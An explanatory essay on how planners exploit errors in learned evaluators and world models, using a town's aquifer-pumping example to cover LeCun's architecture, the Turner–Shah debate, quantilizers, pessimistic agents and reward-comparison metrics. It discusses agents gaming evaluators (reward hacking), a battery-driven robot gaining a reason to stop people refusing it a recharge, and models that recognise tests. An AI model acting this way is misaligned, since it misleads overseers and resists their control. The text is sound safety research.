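| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 73 | 68 |
| 30 | 87 | 73 |
| 100 | 110 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 228 | −88 |
| 10,000 | 300 | −200 |

As the planner searches more plans, the best score keeps rising, but the true value of the chosen plan peaks at a few dozen plans and then collapses. A test on 100 random plans would find nothing wrong with this evaluator about nine times in ten, so a low test error is not enough to make it safe for a planner to search for high scores.

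Most planners search for high-scoring plans instead of drawing plans at random. A forty-year schedule that either pumps or rests each year has 2⁴⁰ versions, about 1.1 trillion. If one in a billion exploits a fault in the world model, a thousand random draws have a one in a million chance of finding such a plan, but a search of every schedule will find about 1,100. A planner can also find these plans without checking every schedule, by making small changes to a plan and keeping those that raise the score. For example, the world model might slightly overstate how much the aquifer refills whenever the pumps restart. Each extra restart then raises the score, so the search will keep adding restarts until they make up most of the plan.

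The plan gets a misleading score inside the simulation, before anyone has pumped any water, so the agent doesn't have to interfere with a gauge as it does with the delusion box.

The same gap between score and result appeared in the 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier, with shopping assistants, self-written program tests and the camera grid, although in those experiments training rather than a planner's search selected for high scores. None of them shows how fast results get worse as a planner considers more plans. The right number of plans to consider for the town would depend on faults that nobody has found yet.

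### LeCun's architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed an agent whose behaviour comes from this kind of search. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* summarises its parts. The world model predicts the important features of a scene instead of every pixel, represents several possible futures, and works on several time scales, so the agent can use one model to plan both a day and a hand movement. Another module, the configurator, adjusts all the others for the current task.

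In a simple version, the actor, which chooses the action sequence, minimises the hard-wired *intrinsic cost*, IC, of each predicted state plus the trainable critic's estimate of later costs:

IC(s₁) + IC(s₂) + … + IC(s_T) + critic(s_T)

which is the n-step calculation from MuZero with costs in place of rewards.

The actor can search by following the gradient, which shows how to change each action to lower the predicted cost. This is efficient, but it finds plans that score well only because the prediction is wrong as readily as it finds good plans. Researchers use the same technique to make adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a neural network to give a badly wrong answer.

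LeCun says designers should build basic drives into the intrinsic cost. His examples include pain, hunger, curiosity, the company of people and pleasure at their joy. He wants this module to be immutable so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. He also proposes cost terms that act as safety guardrails, but according to the summary, he doesn't specify what they are or how the configurator would learn to adjust them. In 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as two guardrails he would build in, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

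A rule against running people over is fairly easy to apply to a predicted state, but empathy is much harder to express as a cost function. Making the cost function immutable stops the agent from rewriting it but also preserves any mistakes the designers made.

#### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that several of these drives would work against human control. An agent that avoids hunger, which for a robot means a low battery, has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the list would not be enough, because nearly any goal gives an agent some reason to stay running and acquire resources. Byrnes also thinks the agent may need curiosity to learn at all.

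The social drives are supposed to counteract this. LeCun describes them only briefly, so Byrnes guesses how someone would build them. In his version, people rate video frames from the robot's camera on whether the robot is with humans, whether those humans are joyful, whether they are praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of these ratings, and the designers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost. An agent could score very well by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

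Byrnes argues that the design has to generalise correctly in two places. The frozen network must give sensible scores to scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic must correctly predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent's search makes both harder because it favours whatever the two components wrongly score as good. For example, an agent that enjoys films of happy people might start editing its own films and discover a strange texture that gets the maximum score. A planner that can invent new technology considers plans unlike anything in history, and if the critic rates one of them far too highly, the search will tend to pick it.

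This objection applies to any learned evaluator. Byrnes does not claim the problem is unsolvable. Some mechanism in the brain makes most people care about others, but nobody yet knows how to write it as code for the intrinsic cost.

*Safety Implications* points out an advantage of this architecture. Because the agent plans explicitly, people who can decode the world model's states could check a plan for catastrophes before the agent acts. A commenter thought such decoding would be extraordinarily hard, though even harder in other designs. If the planner kept proposing plans until one passed, the check would become part of the search. A check that misses one catastrophic plan in a hundred would then let one through after about a hundred such plans.

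#### Leventov's reply

In response to Byrnes, Roman Leventov proposed adding an "altruism controller" to the design, which would record how much of each plan's appeal comes from social drives and how much from others, such as energy or curiosity. Saving energy would normally matter most when the robot plans an arm movement, and people's happiness when it plans a day. If an unusually large share of a day plan's appeal came from energy or resources, the controller would make the agent think again at a higher level or reconfigure the actor.

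Leventov also suggests adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan is good science, good ethics and so on. People and AI systems would keep working out their disagreements about those subjects. He accepts that none of this gives a firm guarantee, that the controller could fail, and that the programme needs an enormous amount of new science. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinion of good philosophy or physics counted, he would have no idea what code to write.

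The controller could catch a plan to hoard batteries, but it would probably miss the plans involving heroin and edited films, because their high scores come from the social drives.

### Turner's argument against aiming at the score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should stop trying to make evaluators strong enough to withstand such a search, and should avoid building agents that aim at an evaluator's output. His argument runs roughly as follows:

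1. The designers succeed in building an agent whose only aim is to find the plan that the evaluator scores highest.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon, and some of them would cause the evaluator to give a score far above what they deserve.
3. Nobody will build an evaluator that scores every plan correctly. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that no trained evaluator would be secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator was somewhat more intelligent.
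4. Some of the misleading plans will score higher than every honest one.
5. A capable agent will therefore look for a misleading plan and carry it out. From the agent's point of view this is not a mistake, since the plan has the high score it was looking for.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. An evaluator with a maximum score of 1 might give that score to some honest plans, but Turner expected many bad plans to reach it too. The argument applies to evaluators that consult a simulated expert or a long human deliberation, and to approval-directed agents if a single action can be as rich as a few paragraphs of text. It doesn't apply if the designers list a few acceptable plans, because the evaluator then can't misjudge a plan.

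Turner illustrates the alternative with two schoolchildren. One wants only to do what his mother would rate as working hard. As he gets smarter, he notices that she overrates any plan that keeps him near the gym, because she has a crush on the gym teacher, so he spends more time there. Eventually he finds an argument that would make her give any plan the highest score. The other child wants to work hard. He also imagines plans and judges them, but he has no reason to look for one that would fool him, because being fooled would leave him working less.

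Turner describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, such as an urge to get away from friends who are talking about a video game before class. Such influences can be imperfect. A person who loses one habit connected with sweets still likes sweets. They also shape which plans the agent thinks of. The diamond-valuing agent he sketches starts with no plan, generates five possible improvements at a time, and accepts the first that it predicts will produce more diamonds. He would create that value by rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds. Training still uses an evaluator, but the finished agent does not aim at the evaluator's score. His later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

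#### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah agreed that a planner can exploit an evaluator's errors, but he asked why instilling values would avoid the problem. A trainer who wants an agent to value diamonds will sometimes mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for showing it to her. The agent may then learn to value pictures. It might also learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the world with quartz. In both cases, the agent uses all its intelligence to pursue the wrong value, without trying to fool an evaluator.

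Generating only a few plans does not solve the problem either. For the agent to achieve much, those few plans must already be unusually good, so some earlier process must have selected them, and that process may have selected for the wrong thing.

Turner answered that small imperfections in a value are harmless, whereas one large upward error in an evaluator can ruin everything. Shah agreed about small imperfections but said that valuing pictures is a different kind of error. He also doubted that an evaluator has to be perfect, saying it only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit it. He added that the evaluator could examine the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan, and could give high scores to plans that would improve the evaluator. Another participant pointed out that the agent would choose such a plan only if it scored higher than every plan that exploits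 the evaluator's errors.

Shah's reply shows that Turner's proposal moves much of the difficulty into training. But a trainer has to judge only what the agent does during training, while an evaluator that guides a planner has to judge every plan the agent may ever consider. This difference favours Turner's proposal if values learned in training stay the same as the agent becomes more capable. Shah doubted they would without the same careful reflection that a good evaluator would need.

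#### Wanting a high score or wanting the outcome

Part of the disagreement is about how an agent uses a score. Let M(plan) be the outcome the world model predicts for a plan, and U the agent's rule for scoring outcomes. One agent wants U(M(plan)) to be as high as possible, while another wants the real outcome to score highly under U and uses U(M(plan)) only to estimate that score.

The two agents behave differently when the world model is wrong. Suppose M wrongly predicts that an aquifer refills overnight if the pumps run backwards. The first agent has found its ideal plan and has no reason to investigate. The second has reason to try one pump first, because it would have no water if it relied on the prediction and the prediction failed. It also has reason to apply Smith and Winkler's correction and to distrust a search method that tends to find overrated plans.

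Byrnes made a similar distinction in his comments on Turner's essay. People do what seems to them a good idea, almost by definition, so in a weak sense every planner picks plans that score well. A hedonist, by contrast, thinks about how to make his own thoughts feel good. Turner's argument is about agents that resemble the hedonist.

However, wanting the real outcome protects an agent only from errors it can recognise. If U is wrong, for example because it gives brine the same score as fresh water, the second agent will make sure that the aquifer really fills with brine. Shah gave the example of an agent that values diamonds and finds a cheaper way to make them that adds impurities. The agent has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and its search for efficiency pushes it towards impure stones that its concept of a diamond wrongly includes.

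Wei Dai suggested that an agent that limits its search would lose to a competitor that searches more widely. Turner thought the wider searcher would lose, because an agent that considers every plan also has to spend effort protecting itself from the worst ones. Wei Dai also pointed out that people already talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies with fairly limited searches, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner thought most of those people had been deliberately misled by others.

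### Choosing from the best ordinary plans

A planner can also limit how hard it searches. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts from a base distribution of ordinary plans, such as those human engineers might draw up. It ranks these by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the best tenth when q = 0.1.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If γ(p) is the probability of plan p in the base distribution, the quantilizer picks p with a probability of at most γ(p)/q. For any measure of harm that is never negative,

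expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary plan

The designers don't need to know which plans are harmful or why the evaluator overrates them. They can use q = 0.1 if ten times the expected harm of ordinary plans is acceptable.

In the earlier example, where one plan in 1,000 exploits a fault, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks such a plan 1 per cent of the time and achieves an expected true value of about 72. With q = 0.01, the risk rises to 10 per cent and the value falls to about 65. With q = 0.001, every plan in the top 0.1 per cent exploits the fault, and the value falls to −200. Picking the best of n random plans has a similar guarantee, because it makes any plan at most n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw. This explains why the table showed good results for 30 plans and very bad ones for 1,000.

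The method gives up the very best plans, and it depends on the base distribution. Turner asked where that distribution and the right q would come from, and doubted that a suitable q exists if every sequence of actions is equally likely. Human plans are a better base, but a city may need a solution that no engineer would propose. The limit also applies only to a single choice, so a planner that quantilizes separately in each of forty years with q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence up to 10⁴⁰ times as likely. It should instead choose one whole policy at the start. If a thousand towns share an aquifer, a plan that is harmless when one town picks it may be ruinous when they all do.

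### Assuming the worst of several models

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent in 2020. It keeps a set of world models and judges each policy by the one that predicts the worst result:

choose the policy π that maximises min over M in the set of E_M[return under π]

The set contains the most probable models, added in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen level β. For a town that would stop pumping at the first decline, wells are worth 100 on a robust aquifer and −20 on a fragile one. If β is 0.6, the set contains only the robust model, which has a probability of 0.7, and the agent drills. If β is 0.9, the set contains both models, so the wells' worst-case value is −20 and the agent builds the pipeline, which is worth 40. The wells have an expected value of 64, so choosing the pipeline lowers the expected value by 24.

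The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a high probability that the designers choose, avoid causing a given kind of event that has never happened before. The designers do not have to specify in advance which events worry them. Over time, the agent also performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

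These results apply to an idealised agent whose set of possible models must include the true one. They cover only unprecedented events, so they do not rule out repeats of disasters that have already happened. The agent's pessimism also makes unprecedented successes less likely. If no mentor ever drills a well, a very pessimistic agent may never drill one either.

Designers can approximate this by training several evaluators and using the lowest score. A bad plan then scores well only if every evaluator overrates it. If five evaluators each overrate one plan in 1,000 independently, all five will overrate only one plan in 10¹⁵. But if a tenth of each evaluator's errors come from data that all five share, all five will overrate at least one plan in 10,000, or at least 100 million in a search over a trillion schedules.

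### Penalising uncertainty

A less severe approach is to subtract a penalty that depends on how uncertain the evaluator is:

penalised score = average score − k × σ

where σ is the evaluator's uncertainty, often measured by how much several copies disagree, and k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 1, an unfamiliar plan that scores 90 with an uncertainty of 40 gets 50, and a familiar one that scores 60 with an uncertainty of 5 gets 55.

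If every plan's true value lies within kσ of its average score, where σ is the evaluator's uncertainty about that plan, then the penalised score (the average minus kσ) is never higher than the true value. The chosen plan is then at most 2kσ worse than the best plan, where σ is the uncertainty about the best plan alone. Large errors about other plans don't weaken this guarantee as long as the evaluator's uncertainty about those plans is also high. However, the planner may reject an excellent plan because nobody has tried anything like it.

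The condition has to hold for every plan the search can reach, and σ is itself an estimate from a learned model. A search for high penalised scores will favour plans that all the copies overrate by the same amount. If the copies were all trained on towns whose aquifers held only fresh water, they may all give an aquifer full of brine the same high score, and the penalty for it will be close to zero.

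## Testing an evaluator whose long-run predictions cannot be awaited

A penalty for disagreement cannot detect an error that every copy of an evaluator shares, so the town has to test for such errors. It can check whether the world model predicts the aquifer well, whether the evaluator ranks futures as residents would, and whether plans chosen with both turn out well.

Passing one of these checks does not imply passing the others. An accurate forecast of brine doesn't help if the evaluator scores brine as highly as fresh water. Even if both components do well on ordinary plans, the planner can still pick a bad one because of the optimiser's curse. A good result can also come from two errors that cancel. If the world model overstates how fast the aquifer refills and the evaluator exaggerates the harm of a low water level, the town may pump the right amount until someone corrects one of the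 errors.

### World models: changed actions and ranked plans

A world model can have a low average prediction error and still compare actions badly. Suppose a year of pumping lowers the water level by 3 metres, a year of rest raises it by 1 metre, and the towns in the records pumped in nine years out of ten.

| | After pumping | After rest | Average error | Predicted benefit of resting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
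| Truth | −3 | +1 | | 4 |
| Model that ignores the action | −2.6 | −2.6 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Model that is always 0.7 too low | −3.7 | +0.3 | 0.70 | 4 |

The two models have nearly the same average error, but a planner can use only the one that is always too low to estimate what resting the pumps would achieve. A tester can discover this by running each model twice from the same state, changing only the action, and comparing the predicted difference in outcomes with the real one. The real difference has to come from a fair comparison, because if towns rested their pumps mainly in wet years, estimates based on their records will overstate the benefit of resting.

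Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this property intervention sensitivity in *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint survey of more than 400 works. They judge world models by the decisions the models make possible. Their criteria also include whether a model can produce rollouts of many steps, whether these respect the laws of the domain, and whether an agent can use the model while acting. The town can check a rollout against the laws of the domain without waiting for the real outcome. In every simulated year, the water that enters the aquifer minus the water that leaves must equal the change in storage, so a forty-year rollout that breaks this balance is wrong regardless of what happens in year forty.

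In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested a learned world model in a version of the survival game Crafter, where zombies and other creatures move partly at random. The model consists of short programs, each of which predicts a few features of the next state when its condition is met. It learned from a single episode of play without rewards or goals. In one test, the researchers mixed the true next state with altered states that break the game's rules, then measured how highly the model ranked the true one. The model did better than a strong earlier method on 16 of 23 game mechanics. The researchers also simulated different strategies in the model and found that the simulations identified the better ones in tasks of several steps.

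Ranking strategies correctly is closer to what a planner needs than predicting single states, but a good overall ranking can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose a world model puts 99 of 100 plans in the right order but predicts the best result for the worst plan. The model orders 98 per cent of all pairs correctly, but the planner picks the worst plan. Testers should therefore also report the true value of the plan the model ranks highest.

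Nobody has a true ranking of forty-year plans that start today. The town could train a model on records up to 1985, have it rank the plans that towns adopted at that time, and compare this ranking with the current state of those towns' aquifers. Such a test would have few cases, and a language model's training data may include the outcomes.

### Evaluators on long records

An evaluator for a language-model agent has to read a long record of messages, tool calls and results. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which tests whether evaluators can pick the better of two such records for the same task. The benchmark contains 1,171 pairs in four families, and random guessing would be right half the time.

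| Task family | Typical faults in the worse record | Pairs | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | Helps with a harmful request, or refuses too late | 51 | 84.8% |
| No suitable tool | Claims to have used a tool that it never called | 275 | 75.6% |
| Complex planning | Follows the old plan after the user changes the request | 484 | 68.8% to 84.6%, depending on difficulty |
| Error recovery | Repeats a failed call without changing it | 361 | 75.4% |

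Most of the records come from real runs by several models. The researchers made others by adding faults to good records, so that an evaluator could not succeed simply by preferring the longer or tidier one. AI judges scored the records against written criteria to decide which in each pair was better. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other. This suggests that most pairs have a clear answer, but it doesn't measure how often the AI labels match people's choices.

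Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators: six reward models that score one record at a time, three models trained to compare records and explain their choice, and twelve general language models. Qwen-Plus, a general model, had the highest average accuracy at 70.0 per cent, followed closely by a reward model with 70 billion parameters at 69.2 per cent. No evaluator was best at everything. GPT-5 led on safety refusals, but on the hardest planning tasks with several user requests it was right only 45.8 per cent of the time, worse than guessing.

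Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The general models' accuracy fell most steeply, probably because they had to read both records at once. The size of the drop is uncertain because few pairs can be that long, since even the hardest planning records average about 6,500 tokens each. As the number of turns increased, average accuracy first rose, from 58.5 per cent for records of up to five turns to 68.3 per cent for 16 to 20, then fell to 57.5 per cent above 30. In those longest conversations, the general models scored 65.8 per cent, compared with 52.0 per cent for the reward models.

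Some of the evaluators' mistakes would also matter for long-run planning. The evaluators often failed to penalise a harmful final step that followed many helpful ones. An evaluator with this fault could give a high score to a plan with thirty-nine good years of pumping followed by ruin. The evaluators also tended to reward unnecessary tool calls, which an agent could exploit by making more of them.

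*CUARewardBench* (2025), a related benchmark, tests how well evaluators can judge from screenshots whether a computer-using agent completed its task and whether each step was correct. Judging steps is closer to the work of an overseer who approves one action at a time.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether better judgement led to better results. In a separate test of tool use, an agent based on Qwen3-32B made four attempts at each task, and an evaluator picked one. Picking at random scored 49.3, and always picking a successful attempt when there was one would have scored 61.5.

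| Evaluator | Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench | Score of the chosen attempts | Share of the possible gain over random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 55.1 | 48% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 54.2 | 40% |
| RRM-32B | 66.5% | 52.4 | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.5% | 52.1 | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.7% | 49.4 | 1% |

The more accurate evaluators produced better results, which is good evidence that the benchmark measures something useful. But choosing among four attempts tests an evaluator far less severely than searching through thousands of plans, as a planner does. The results were also all in the records already, whereas the town's evaluator has to judge what happens after the record ends.

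### Low test error and high regret

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that accuracy on a test set guarantees accuracy only on similar data, and that optimising a reward function necessarily takes an agent to different data. The average error on the test set can therefore be tiny even when the agent's regret is large.

Suppose the town tests its evaluator on 10,000 plans, and it scores 9,999 of them perfectly. The remaining plan, which refills the aquifer with seawater, is worth −200, but the evaluator scores it 70. The average error is therefore 270/10,000, or 0.027. The best plan is worth 64 and scores 64, so a planner that searches all 10,000 plans picks the seawater plan, with a regret of 264. Adding 990,000 ordinary plans to the test would reduce the average error to 0.00027 but leave the regret at 264.

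A short calculation shows when a low test error does protect the town. Let ε be the average error and p(x) the share of the test data that consists of plan x. The error on plan x can be at most ε/p(x), because a larger error on that plan alone would push the average above ε. The planner may underrate the best plan and overrate the one it chooses, so

regret ≤ ε/p(best plan) + ε/p(chosen plan)

If each of these two plans makes up at least 1 per cent of the test data, an average error of 0.027 limits the regret to 5.4. But most of the trillion or so possible forty-year schedules must each make up less than a billionth of the data, which makes the limit useless. A quantilizer avoids this problem. If it picks from the best tenth of the ordinary plans that supplied the test data, the expected error on its choice is at most ten times the average error, or 0.27.

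Another common test is to train an agent on the learned reward function and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain two ways this can mislead. A good reward function can fail because training did not produce an agent that optimises it, and a bad one can pass because its faults concern options the agent did not need. Suppose residents prefer the pipeline to light pumping and light pumping to heavy pumping, but the evaluator ranks the pipeline first, heavy pumping second and light pumping last. An agent that uses this evaluator builds the pipeline and passes, but if the pipeline later breaks, the agent pumps heavily.

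### Comparing reward functions without training an agent

A tester can instead compare the learned reward function with a trusted one. Subtracting their numbers is not enough, because very different numbers can lead to the same choices. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Neither does *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over T steps, the discounted additions sum to

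γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, the term with Φ(s_T) shrinks towards zero. The term with Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan that starts from today's aquifer, so the ranking of plans does not change.

Gleave and colleagues built a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores these differences. It converts each reward function into a standard form in which any shaping cancels out. It then draws transitions (a state, an action and the next state) from a chosen distribution and measures the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards:

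EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC comes with a guarantee. Suppose one agent acts optimally for the learned reward function and another for the true one, R. By the standard of R, the first agent does worse by at most

16K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the rewards, and K is large if either agent would often make transitions that are rare in the chosen distribution. The regret therefore goes to zero as the distance goes to zero, even in an environment the tester has never seen, provided the distribution covers what the agents will do there. However, the bound can be very loose. With 20 states, 5 actions and a uniform distribution, K can be as large as 2,000. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 100, but the bound may stay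 above 100 until the distance falls to about 0.00003.

#### What STARC adds

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC compares regret with the size of the rewards instead of with how much the agent's choices could matter. If the best and worst policies differ by only 2, a regret of 1 is large, however big the individual rewards are. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and that a large distance means some pair of policies has a large regret. Any other distance with both guarantees differs from a STARC distance by at most constant factors.

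One way to compute a STARC distance begins by choosing any fixed policy π and replacing each reward with

average over s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ] − V^π(s)

This measures how much better action a is than what π would do on average. If π chooses between wells worth 64 and a pipeline worth 40 by tossing a coin, its value is 52, so the wells get +12 and the pipeline −12. An evaluator that adds 100 to both options gives the same result, and one that doubles both gives +24 and −24. The method then divides each set of numbers by its overall size, which removes the doubling, and measures the distance between the two sets.

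STARC also ignores differences that average out. Suppose one reward function gives drilling 100 if the aquifer is robust and −20 if it is fragile, while another always gives drilling 64. If the chance of a fragile aquifer is 0.3, both average 64, so STARC treats them as equivalent and EPIC does not. If the true chance is 0.6, the first function averages only 28, which is less than the pipeline's 40, so the pipeline is now the better plan under the first function and drilling is still better under the second. A STARC distance computed with a wrong world model can therefore be wrong. EPIC's standard form does not depend on how likely each transition is, so its guarantee can hold even if the chance of a fragile aquifer changes.

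Skalse and colleagues measured how well each distance correlated with regret in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same measure of size, and 0.873 for a STARC distance that used a different one. Estimates were less reliable in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states. Two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, were estimated to be about 0.90 apart, compared with 1.38 for an unrelated function and 1.71 for the opposite one. The estimates ranked the three pairs correctly, but the size of any single estimate would have been misleading. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that almost all reward functions lie close to 0.5 apart under one STARC distance, so a distance of 0.5 does not mean that a reward function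 is half right.

All of these comparisons need a trusted reward function, which the town doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a substitute from a large amount of human data. If the substitute's EPIC distance from the true reward function is at most ε, any other evaluator's distance from the true reward function is at most its distance from the substitute plus ε. But the town would still have to find out ε. They also suggest grouping evaluators trained in different ways, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. But evaluators with the same gap in their training data would also agree with each other.

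### Checking an agent's values with a few questions

The town might only need to know whether an agent's values are good enough, without measuring how far off they are. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest test that can settle this for any agent, like a driving test. An agent with policy π is ε-aligned if, from every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

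where both values use the human's reward function. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function. They also assume that this function is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. Suppose the features are discounted years of cheap water and of healthy wetland, and the town has three plans:

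| Plan | Cheap water | Healthy wetland |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy pumping | 12 | 0 |
| Light pumping | 8 | 10 |
| No pumping | 0 | 12 |

If residents value both features equally, light pumping is best, scoring 18 against 12 for each of the other plans. An agent with weight w for water and v for the wetland prefers light to heavy pumping if v > 0.4w, and light pumping to none if v < 4w. So two questions are enough to test it: "Do you prefer light pumping to heavy?" and "Do you prefer light pumping to none?" An agent that answers yes to both will choose light pumping, even if it values the wetland three times as much as water. An indifferent agent must fail the test, because one whose weights are both zero considers every plan optimal and might pump heavily.

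A longer task produces one such inequality for every inferior action in every state, but many of them follow from the others, so the tester doesn't need to ask about them separately. Brown and colleagues prove that efficient, exact verification is possible if the tester can ask for the agent's weights, its rewards, its values for states and actions, or its preferences between trajectories. Watching actions alone is not enough, because an agent that makes a ruinous choice one time in a thousand will usually get through a hundred trials without making it. If the tester can design the test environments, two are enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments.

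For current agents, the assumption of rationality probably fails first. A real planner searches only some of the possible plans and uses an imperfect world model. It could answer both questions correctly and still pump heavily because its model wrongly predicts that the wetland will stay healthy. A language model may also choose actions that don't match its answers to questions about values, especially if it can recognise the test.

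The assumption about features is also doubtful. If the agent's reward includes the gauge reading, questions about water and wetland will not reveal it. An exact test requires the tester to know the residents' reward function, including how much they value the wetland compared with water. For people who can't write down such a function, Brown and colleagues offer only an approximate test, which they tried in a driving simulation.

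### Forecasts that have to agree with each other

Some errors in a forty-year forecast show up at once because its parts contradict each other. The probability that the aquifer is dry at some point in the next twenty years can't exceed the probability for the next forty. Suppose the town's model gives a 0.3 probability of an early decline, a 0.5 probability of ruin after a decline and a 0.05 probability of ruin without one. It is then committed to

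0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185

as the overall probability of ruin. If it answers 0.08 when someone asks for that probability directly, at least one of its four answers is wrong. The town can test an evaluator in the same way, by describing one future as "the water falls by 20 metres" and again as "30 of the 50 metres remain". The two descriptions should get the same score.

Forecasts should also be consistent over time. If the model expects its probability of ruin to rise next year, it should already have raised it. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities it might give next year. This also limits how much a forecast should move. If p is today's probability, then for a consistent forecaster

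expected sum of squared changes ≤ p(1 − p)

At p = 0.3 the limit is 0.21. A forecast that swings between 0.2 and 0.4 every year adds 0.04 with each swing and passes the limit after six swings. A single forecast can pass it by chance, but if forecasts for many aquifers move this much on average, the model is revising its forecasts too much in response to new information. The town can discover this in six years, long before it knows which aquifers fail.

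A model can pass all of these tests and still be wrong, for example by always giving every aquifer a zero probability of ruin. When two answers contradict each other, the tests also don't show which one is wrong. If the true probability of ruin is 0.185, training the model to make its answers consistent could lower the correct ones to match the mistaken 0.08.

### Early signs in place of late outcomes

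Economists have a similar problem when they want to know how a job-training programme affects lifetime earnings. Susan Athey and colleagues developed the *surrogate index* for such cases. It uses older records, in which the late outcome Y is known, to predict Y from a set of early signs S:

index(S) = average of Y among past cases with early signs S

The researcher then measures how a new programme changes the early signs, S, and uses the result to predict the change in the late outcome, Y. This works if the programme affects Y only through S, so that once S is known, the programme gives no further information about Y. The relationship between S and Y must also be the same in the new cases as in the old records.

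Suppose the early sign is the water level after five years. Half the towns in the records pumped lightly for forty years. They had 40 metres of water in year five, and their wells turned out to be worth 80. The other half pumped heavily throughout, had 20 metres in year five, and ended with −40. A straight line through these results gives

index = 6 × (level in metres) − 160

Suppose a region installs water meters, and the share of towns that pump lightly rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The average level in year five rises from 30 to 36 metres, so the index predicts a gain of 36. That prediction is correct if the additional towns keep pumping lightly, as the towns in the records did.

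A planner that searches for the highest index finds a plan that rests the pumps for five years, which leaves 50 metres of water and scores 140, and then pumps heavily for the other thirty-five. Suppose this plan is really worth −30. The planner still chooses it over light pumping, which is worth 80 and scores 80. In the records, a high water level in year five meant that a town was careful and would stay careful. The planner's schedule produces the high level without the later care, so two towns with the same level can now have very different futures, depending on their plans. This violates the index's key assumption, even though the index was exactly right for every town in the records.

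Part of the error comes from extending the line beyond 40 metres, but even if the town caps the index at 80, the bad plan still ties with light pumping. The index's predictions, like those of a value function learned from an older policy, hold only if whoever acts after year five behaves as people did before.

Adding early signs to the index, such as the capacity of the installed pumps, can help. Pump capacity may reveal a plan to pump heavily later, unless the planner delays buying the pumps until year six. The town could instead keep some signs out of the planner's score and use them as a check. If the water level is high but a sign that usually rises with it has not risen, the plan probably raised the level in an unusual way. This check loses its value once the planner selects plans using those signs too.

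The town can also test the method over a shorter period by letting the planner choose pumping schedules for a few small wells, using an index based on first-year signs, and comparing its predictions with the results in year five. If the index fails for the plans the planner selected, the town has good reason not to trust a forty-year version. If it succeeds, the town still has no evidence about plans whose damage begins after year five.

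## Proving limits on an evaluator's errors or a plan's risks

The town has no data from future years, but it may still be able to prove something about them. Such a proof usually involves checking a condition on a single step, in every state the aquifer could be in, and showing that this condition limits what can happen over any number of steps. The check depends on the world model because it uses the model's probabilities for each step.

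### Value functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation

A correct value function satisfies V^π(s) = E[r + γV^π(s′)] in every state. A learned value function V usually misses by some amount, the *Bellman residual*. Let δ be the largest residual in any state, and let Δ be the largest difference between V and the true value V^π. In every state,

V(s) − V^π(s) = ( V(s) − E[r + γV(s′)] ) + γE[ V(s′) − V^π(s′) ]

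The first part is at most δ in size and the second is at most γΔ, so

Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

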